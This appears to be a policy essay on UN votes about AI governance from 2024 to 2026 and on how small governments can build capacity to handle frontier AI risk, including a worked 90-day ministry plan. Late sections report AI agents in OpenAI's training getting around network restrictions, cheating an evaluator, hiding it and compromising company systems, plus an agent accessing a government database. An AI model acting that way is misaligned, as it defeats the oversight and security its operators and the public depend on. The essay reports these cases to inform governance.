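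Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against. None of them has nuclear weapons, so their own military plans don't easily explain their votes. Argentina's government has moved very close to Washington, and the Central African Republic relies on Russian forces for its security. These ties may be enough to explain those two votes.

### A panel approved twice

In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue on governing it, again without a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* includes the text. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on behalf of all member states, so co-sponsorship mattered much less than in 2024. Governments agreed to receive scientific assessments and hold meetings, both limited to civilian AI, but did not promise to regulate anything.

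In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, this time by a vote. According to the United Nations, 117 governments voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote on who should advise them about AI. Some may have lost their voting rights over unpaid dues, and others may have thought the result was certain, but their absence does not suggest that they saw the choice of scientists as a priority.

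American allies voted for the panel, alongside Russia and China, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), so the allies were evidently not following Washington on every AI vote. The European Union repeated its support in June in its *EU Statement* (2026), congratulating the panel's co-chairs and looking forward to their first report. Five months later it opposed a Russian draft that expressed support for the same panel.

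### The vote of November 2026

Russia presented its draft to the Second Committee as a review of the first year of the panel and the dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the 13-paragraph draft, which left out military uses, according to Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The draft affirmed the UN's central role in discussions of AI and endorsed technology transfer and "digital sovereignty", a state's control over its own digital systems and data. РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports that the negotiators had removed some disputed passages and added proposals from several regional groups.

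The Committee approved the draft in late November by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Russian outlets give 42. The higher figure fits the attendance better because it brings the total to 183, and delegations cast 183 and 184 votes on two other drafts that day. With 42 abstentions, the total would be only 178.

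On the higher figure, 43 percent of the states that voted or abstained supported the draft. It still passed, because abstentions do not count under the Assembly's rules. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told Sputnik that the draft's supporters wanted a digital future "without being dictated to by a handful of states and corporations" (*Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative*, 2026). A full Assembly vote was due in December.

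The number of opponents stands out, although a recorded vote was not unusual. The Second Committee put 12 of that day's 13 texts to a vote, and a year earlier it had voted even on consumer product safety, with two governments against. In November 2025, 174 governments supported the text on technology and development, and only Argentina and the United States opposed it. In 2026 the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and others joined the United States in opposing a text on AI.

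### What governments gave as their reasons

Most of the explanations EconoTimes reports are about UN procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before its substantive discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called their objections mainly procedural. Britain said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus, which doesn't explain why governments disagreed. Mexico voted in favour but wanted others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue.

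The American objection, that the draft favoured certain technologies and approaches over others, came closest to an argument about AI itself. It probably referred to open-source technology, which anyone can download and modify, because Chumakov said that other delegations had complained about the attention it received. Governments have good reasons to disagree about open models. These models can make a country less dependent on a few foreign companies, but their developers cannot withdraw them once somebody finds a dangerous use. In its reported explanation, the United States raised neither point and asked only for equal treatment of different technologies, a principle that is not specific to AI.

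Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful part in creating AI and writing its rules. This is a position on who should benefit and who should decide, and a government can hold it for good reasons without knowing how a model works. In the reported explanations, no government discussed what current systems can do, how they fail or which risks need international action.

Lack of experience with such problems cannot explain this for every government. On the day of the Security Council's meeting in September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Australia's officials must have been thinking about the risks of AI agents. Two months later, they objected to the Russian draft mainly on procedural grounds, because delegates explain a vote by reference to the text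 before them, and this text was about institutions and development. The explanations are therefore weak evidence that governments knew little about AI, and much better evidence that AI did not decide the vote.

### Disagreement through learning or through alignment

Governments may have found more to object to by 2026 because they had learned more about their own interests. In 2024 a phrase such as "capacity-building" was easy to accept because nobody had attached institutions or budgets to it. After a year of panel meetings and a first global dialogue, officials could see where a UN process might lead. Chumakov offered a similar explanation, saying that opponents disliked the priority for developing countries and the draft's concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology. If he was right, the vote reflected a real disagreement over who should gain from AI.

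But Chumakov was defending his own draft, and the July 2024 resolution fits his account poorly. It also put developing countries first, but it passed without opposition and with American support. The American position has hardened since then, but the Europeans were still supporting the UN panel in 2026, so hostility to the UN's work on AI cannot explain their votes. Something else about the Russian draft must have mattered to them, whether the sponsor, the procedure or particular phrases.

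The draft's paragraph on human rights makes political alignment a more likely explanation for the votes. Коммерсантъ quotes it as saying that human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The American-led resolution of March 2024 uses the same wording. The United States therefore voted against a text that repeated language from its own earlier resolution, and North Korea co-sponsored that text. This is weak evidence that either government had changed its mind about human rights.

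A government's vote on a text may not reflect its position on the subject. That same day, the United States opposed a draft on sand and dust storms because it mentioned meetings in Tehran. Some governments may likewise have based their votes on Russia's sponsorship, almost five years into its full-scale war in Ukraine, and given procedural reasons because these were more polite.

Some governments' voting records also suggest alignment with an ally. North Korea voted with Russia on military AI in 2024 and on nuclear command in 2025, then co-sponsored Russia's draft in 2026. Paraguay was the only government to join the United States in opposing the panel's members in February, and it voted against the Russian draft in November. Two or three votes cannot prove that either government was following an ally, but neither record includes a break with the ally that would suggest a separate analysis.

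Alignment does not explain every vote, though. Mexico voted differently from the United States and Canada, and America's allies had voted differently from the United States in February. The 47 abstentions are harder to interpret, since some may have come from governments that depend on both Western aid and Russian or Chinese support. Researchers could learn more by tracking each government's votes on AI since 2024 and checking whether it gave new reasons when its vote changed.

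Judging by the available explanations, the alignment reading is stronger for November 2026, but many delegations had clearly learned something, mostly about mandates, forums and competing UN processes. Such knowledge serves real interests. In 2023, for instance, Russia insisted that autonomous weapons belonged in a forum where it could block decisions, and in 2026 it took civilian AI to one where it could win with 79 votes.

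Zambia's reason for abstaining is the hardest to attribute to an ally. It abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing and least developed countries to participate meaningfully in the second global dialogue. This objection required no technical knowledge of AI, but Zambia had compared what the draft promised with what its own officials would need to attend.

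## What this implies for state capacity on frontier AI risk

Zambia's delegates asked who would pay for poorer countries to attend a dialogue on AI. A government that attends also needs an informed position. Whether it has one depends on its state capacity, meaning the staff, knowledge, procedures and legal powers to analyse a problem and act on it. Governments have less time to prepare for frontier AI than they had for weapons or cyber law, and much less access to the facts.

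### What carries over from weapons and cyber law

If the UN asked every government about frontier AI tomorrow, probably few would reply individually. Only 49 did so on autonomous weapons and a few dozen on military AI, and 37 have published positions on cyber law, so 40 or 50 separate replies is a reasonable guess. The most detailed would come mainly from governments that had already started work. Governments that returned year after year to draft a text, as Brazil and Costa Rica did, would probably develop more detailed views. Governments with large AI companies would resist rules that threatened those companies.

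Small states have more at stake in frontier AI than they did in autonomous weapons. Very few countries build frontier models, but almost all have companies and public bodies that use AI, so a small state could be harmed if a system fails or if new rules cut off its access. Its officials can also study AI use at home, for example by asking the tax office what AI it has bought.

Information about frontier models is much harder to get than information about the law on cyber operations. A lawyer working on cyber operations can read the treaties, court judgments and other governments' positions from her desk. The companies that build frontier models have not published everything they know about them, and few governments can run their own tests. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) point out in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that many states have no infrastructure for testing AI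 safety.

AI also changes faster than a UN forum works. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that rate, it would grow between 3.3 and 8 times in a year, the usual interval between General Assembly resolutions on a subject, and between 11 and 64 times in the two years that the CCW's parties have just given their group on autonomous weapons. These figures measure task complexity, not danger, and the trend may not last. Within a national position, a judgement about which models are dangerous may be out of date in months, but a decision about who can order a hospital to disconnect an AI system should last for years.

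### The weaknesses in encryption

While testing unreleased models in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that some of the internet's cryptography is weaker than its users had assumed. Websites, banks and government services use cryptography to prove who they are and to keep connections private, and much of it relies on mathematical problems thought too hard to solve. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, and that there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics.

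The companies had already told the US government about the discoveries and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates. Three days before their statement, American agencies had warned of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). British and Australian agencies joined the call to move to post-quantum cryptography faster (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). A week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

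Our diplomat's government could not learn from the public statements which methods were broken. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Some companies knew more than the public. The head of the internet firm Cloudflare said it had received a briefing, and he advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves, the two main methods for securing web connections, were affected. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the National Security Agency (NSA) had stopped the companies' cryptography research and proposed rules for any that continues, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. Under such rules, most foreign officials would have even less access to the evidence.

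The secrecy is reasonable, because if the companies had sent their methods to 193 governments, the methods would probably have leaked before anyone replaced the vulnerable systems. A UN forum therefore cannot expect its members to analyse such evidence. If one had asked its members about the weaknesses in December, nearly all of them could only have repeated the American announcement.

Governments could still act on the warning if they knew their own systems. Replacing vulnerable encryption requires knowing which services use it, who maintains them and whether the supplier's contract covers the work. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own migration to be several years away, but have moved it up to the first half of 2027. A government that first has to find out which of its services use vulnerable encryption will take longer.

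Technical staff can also infer more from a vague warning. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, noticed which methods the NSA was telling operators to remove and inferred that the secret might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. He could be wrong, but a ministry with one person able to follow his reasoning would know which systems to check first.

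### Bodies that inform governments about frontier AI

Governments can now get help from several bodies, most of them less than four years old. One is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in their personal capacity. The UN does not review or approve their findings, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel writes a yearly report and shorter briefs on urgent subjects, but does not tell governments what to do.

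The panel finished its first report in three months, Xinhua noted, and published it on 1 July 2026. The *Preliminary Report* mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may get clear evidence only when it is too late. The summary is available in all six official UN languages, but the panel at first offered the full text only in English and French, so an official in Lima or Amman who read neither had to rely on the summary.

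The panel's reports feed into the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting held each year. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first one, in Geneva in July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the next, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Governments do not negotiate at the Dialogue. Before the first meeting, Camelli and de Mooij warned against filling it with scripted national statements. Three-minute statements from all 163 delegations would have taken more than eight hours.

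According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs' summary of the first Dialogue lists four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the divides in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. Loss of control over AI is not one of them, although the panel had published its warning five days before the meeting. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the delegations' statements, whose common theme was access to the technology, and finds very little in them about which forum should deal with AI's risks to peace and security.

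Some governments have technical bodies of their own. Britain set up an AI safety institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its staff test some frontier models before release, with the developers' cooperation. The American government has a similar centre. A network of such institutes was formed in November 2024 by the EU and nine countries, namely Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Its members have run joint tests to compare their methods. Kenya was the only African founder, and none came from Latin America.

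The International AI Safety Report draws on a wider group. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 summit in Britain, and about 30 of them nominated experts to advise its writers. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, now also co-chairs the UN panel. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with two short updates in between because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. The report summarises published research and, like the UN panel, leaves policy to governments. An official who spent a week reading it would learn more than she would from most UN speeches, but nothing about her own country's systems.

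UNIDIR covers the military side. In the summer of 2026 it opened a centre on AI, peace and security with money from Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. In October it announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers. It also announced work on voluntary guidelines for the defence industry and on misuse by armed groups. The institute's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The centre has published too little to judge whether it will improve governments' positions. Its funders disagree about almost everything else in this field, which may protect its independence or limit what it can say about any of them.

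Most governments had little part in the earlier efforts. The UN's advisory body on AI reported in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that 118 countries, or 61 percent of the UN's 193 members, belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Most of the 118 are in the Global South. Only seven countries belonged to all of the initiatives. Natorski likewise finds that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the main talks on AI.

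The finding that 118 governments belonged to none of the seven initiatives mostly reflects who was invited, though it is often taken as a sign that these governments are not interested. One of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so only the G7's seven members could have belonged to them all. The advisory body also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, which were open to every government. Many of the 118 came to Geneva when the UN held a meeting there that any government could attend. Even if all 75 UN members that belonged to at least one initiative sent delegations, about 88 of the 163 delegations must have come from the 118. Attending a two-day meeting does not mean a government has a policy, but lack of interest does not explain why the 118 were missing from the initiatives.

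### More agendas, more staff or shared experts

People who want governments to be better prepared for frontier risk disagree about where to start. Some would put the subject on more agendas, because officials work on whatever has a deadline and a single forum can fail. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that having several centres of effort protects against setbacks at any one of them. The CCW had such a setback when two governments held back a text that most of the others wanted. The present forums also leave gaps. For example, the UN panel cannot study military AI, although an agent could escape its operators in an army as well as in a company.

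More UN agenda items mean more requests for the same few people to answer. Camelli and de Mooij cite a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide by November 2025, and a diplomat would have to read about six a day to get through them in a year. About three quarters of UN members sent no reply of their own on autonomous weapons. Another request would probably produce more text borrowed from others, and it might also commit governments to positions before they understand what they are giving up.

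Others would hire technical staff first. Pritchett and colleagues' warning against giving new organisations tasks they cannot yet handle supports this order. So does a remark at the Dialogue by Song Haitao, a member of the UN panel, that countries of the Global South generally lack capacity in technical evaluation, safety audits and standard-setting, as reported by Xinhua. An engineer who can read a safety evaluation is useful in every forum and can also help the health ministry buy software.

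Technical experts are expensive, and the companies that build AI want to hire them too. A small ministry could spend two years training someone and then lose them. It may also struggle to justify the post to its finance ministry if nobody outside is asking for the country's position. In China, for example, the growing treaty agenda created the demand for arms control experts. Even a good engineer in a small country cannot test unreleased models or read what the NSA has classified.

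Pooling experts in a region would spread the cost. Camelli and de Mooij propose regional hubs, with shared access to computing power and perhaps a voluntary trust fund. Experts at a hub would also learn of more failures than those in any one member country. The UN panel observes in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026) that no single country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The African Union's work on cyber law is an encouraging precedent, because its jurists took a clear position on sovereignty that differed from that of the government that had paid for the training.

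But by October 2026, no African Union member had followed that common text with a new position of its own. The common text may have made national work seem less urgent, although a lack of lawyers would explain the absence of new positions equally well. A regional hub could tell Malawi that a model was unsafe, but only Malawi could order its hospitals to stop using it. Companies and the US government would also hesitate to share a secret like the encryption weaknesses with an office that answers to 55 governments.

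Nobody has tested these approaches against each other, but the record on weapons, cyber law and science policy suggests that sustained help does more for a small government than another request for its views. That favours starting with one or two competent people in each country and leaving model testing to a regional hub. New agenda items would be most useful where no forum covers the risk and governments have somebody who can answer.

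### Designing a better request

Governments will keep receiving requests, and the people who draft them can make informed answers more likely. The method with the best evidence is following up on the answers later. Creamer and Simmons found that repeated reporting under the Convention against Torture helped reduce torture, and the Security Council's committee on weapons of mass destruction recorded more legislation over the years in which it sent questions back. Both cases come from outside AI and rest on legal obligations. A government that expects hard questions about a voluntary reply may prefer not to send one. The Dialogue could still start gently by asking delegations in May 2027 what has changed at home since July 2026.

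Good evidence also supports paying governments to prepare, at least if the aim is to create offices and laws. UNESCO's help to Lebanon and Canada's funding of training for the African Union's common position both preceded a finished text. The evidence that paid help improves analysis is weaker, because a council can exist and do very little. A funder can also influence which questions a government studies. The UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget, as Camelli and de Mooij note, so the Dialogue depends on voluntary contributions and on what existing UN bodies can spare.

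A forum could also require each reply to name the office responsible for the subject at home. Tanzania's research council stalled when nobody with influence backed it, while Luxembourg, which had a working group on autonomous weapons, sent the UN a carefully argued reply. This evidence is only moderate, because governments that care about a subject are more likely both to create an office and to write well. But the requirement takes almost no effort to meet, and other governments would know whom to call when an AI failure crosses a border.

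Asking narrower questions might help as well. Published positions on cyber law are more specific than most replies on autonomous weapons, though this is partly because governments without a lawyer did not publish a position. Requests about AI have been very broad so far. In March 2026 the Dialogue's co-chairs asked for "perspectives, priorities and proposals", according to the South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Governments were among those invited to reply, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opens call for input*. One question was what outcomes would make the first Dialogue a success, which any ministry could answer without knowing how AI works. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) answers it with proposals on historical responsibility and indigenous knowledge, which is a fair response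 to so open a question. Ministries would find it much harder to bluff if the co-chairs asked who in the government can order a public body to disconnect an AI agent, and when somebody last practised doing so.

The evidence is weakest for allowing more time. Ten of the 25 governments in the last UN expert group on cyber operations contributed no legal position, despite having about two years. More time probably helps a ministry that has already assigned somebody to the work, but on frontier AI, a long deadline also makes the answer less current. A forum could deal with this by asking for a full position every two or three years and a page of changes in between. The UN panel can work faster than the General Assembly. It published its brief on loss of control on 21 September 2026, less than three months after the end of the incident that prompted it.

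### A hypothetical ministry with 90 days

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the UN asks every government for its views on the risk of losing control over AI. In one country, the request goes to a ministry where three officials between them handle everything from broadband licences to data protection. They have 90 days to reply, or about 64 working days. One official can spend half her time on the reply, and the other two can each spend a day a week, which gives just under 58 days of work in total.

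Officials could send a copied answer after an afternoon's work without learning anything about AI. It might say that the country recognises both the opportunities and the risks of AI, stresses the importance of human oversight, and calls for capacity-building that leaves no country behind. All of this would be true, but it would be just as true under another country's name.

A useful answer needs most of the time available.

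| Days | Work | Days of staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Name a lead official, list who must clear the reply, narrow the question | 4 |
| 8–21 | Read the UN panel's brief, its critics and the latest International AI Safety Report | 9 |
| 22–49 | Ask twelve public bodies which AI agents they run and who can stop them | 18 |
| 50–56 | Hold a half-day exercise with the tax office and the cyber security agency | 4 |
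| 57–66 | Draft two pages, marking where ministries disagree | 6 |
| 67–85 | Clear the text with other ministries and the minister | 12 |
| 86–90 | Send the reply and write a note for the next official | 3 |

This comes to 56 days, so one illness would disrupt the plan. If time runs short, the officials should cut the reading rather than the survey, because others have already summarised the research but nobody else will find out what the country's own offices are running.

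In the first week, the lead official needs a definition of loss of control. The UN panel defines it as people being unable to reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. Three officials cannot work out how likely that is for the world's most advanced models, but they can find out whether people in their own government can direct, constrain and stop the systems it uses. They decide to answer that question properly and say less about the rest.

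The reading should include a real disagreement. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. The UN's AI panel accepts in its brief that both companies neglected basic security, but is more worried that today's training can produce agents that pursue their own aims and hide what they are doing. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglects ordinary corporate liability.

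The two readings lead to different policies. If careless companies are the main problem, a small country can do a good deal alone by making suppliers liable for damage and writing stricter contracts. If training produces agents that hide their behaviour, contracts will not be enough, and the country will need test results from a regional hub or another government's institute. The officials might reasonably decide to start with contracts, which they control, and ask others for help with testing. They would then have taken a position on a disputed point and could explain their reasons.

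The survey takes the most time because public bodies are slow to answer. The officials ask each body what AI agents it runs, what those agents can change without a person's approval, and who can switch them off. They also ask which encryption each service uses, since someone will have to collect that information anyway. Suppose nine of the twelve bodies reply, four of those nine run agents that can alter records by themselves, and in one case only the foreign supplier can shut the agent down.

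In the exercise, participants imagine that an AI agent at the tax office starts changing the bank details for refunds on a Friday evening. They cannot agree on who may take the system offline, and they discover that the supplier's emergency number is a sales line. These failures are embarrassing, but they give the minister specific problems to fix, and the government could fix them even if the UN never read the reply.

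In their two pages, they would report that four of nine public bodies use AI agents that can act without approval. They would leave out the bodies' names, which would help an attacker, but would name the office now authorized to disconnect such systems. They would ask for a rule requiring companies to warn the affected government within a fixed time when an agent breaks into its systems, and they would admit that the country cannot test a frontier model itself. An outsider could check most of this a year later, starting with whether the office responsible for disconnection exists and whether the tax office has a better telephone number.
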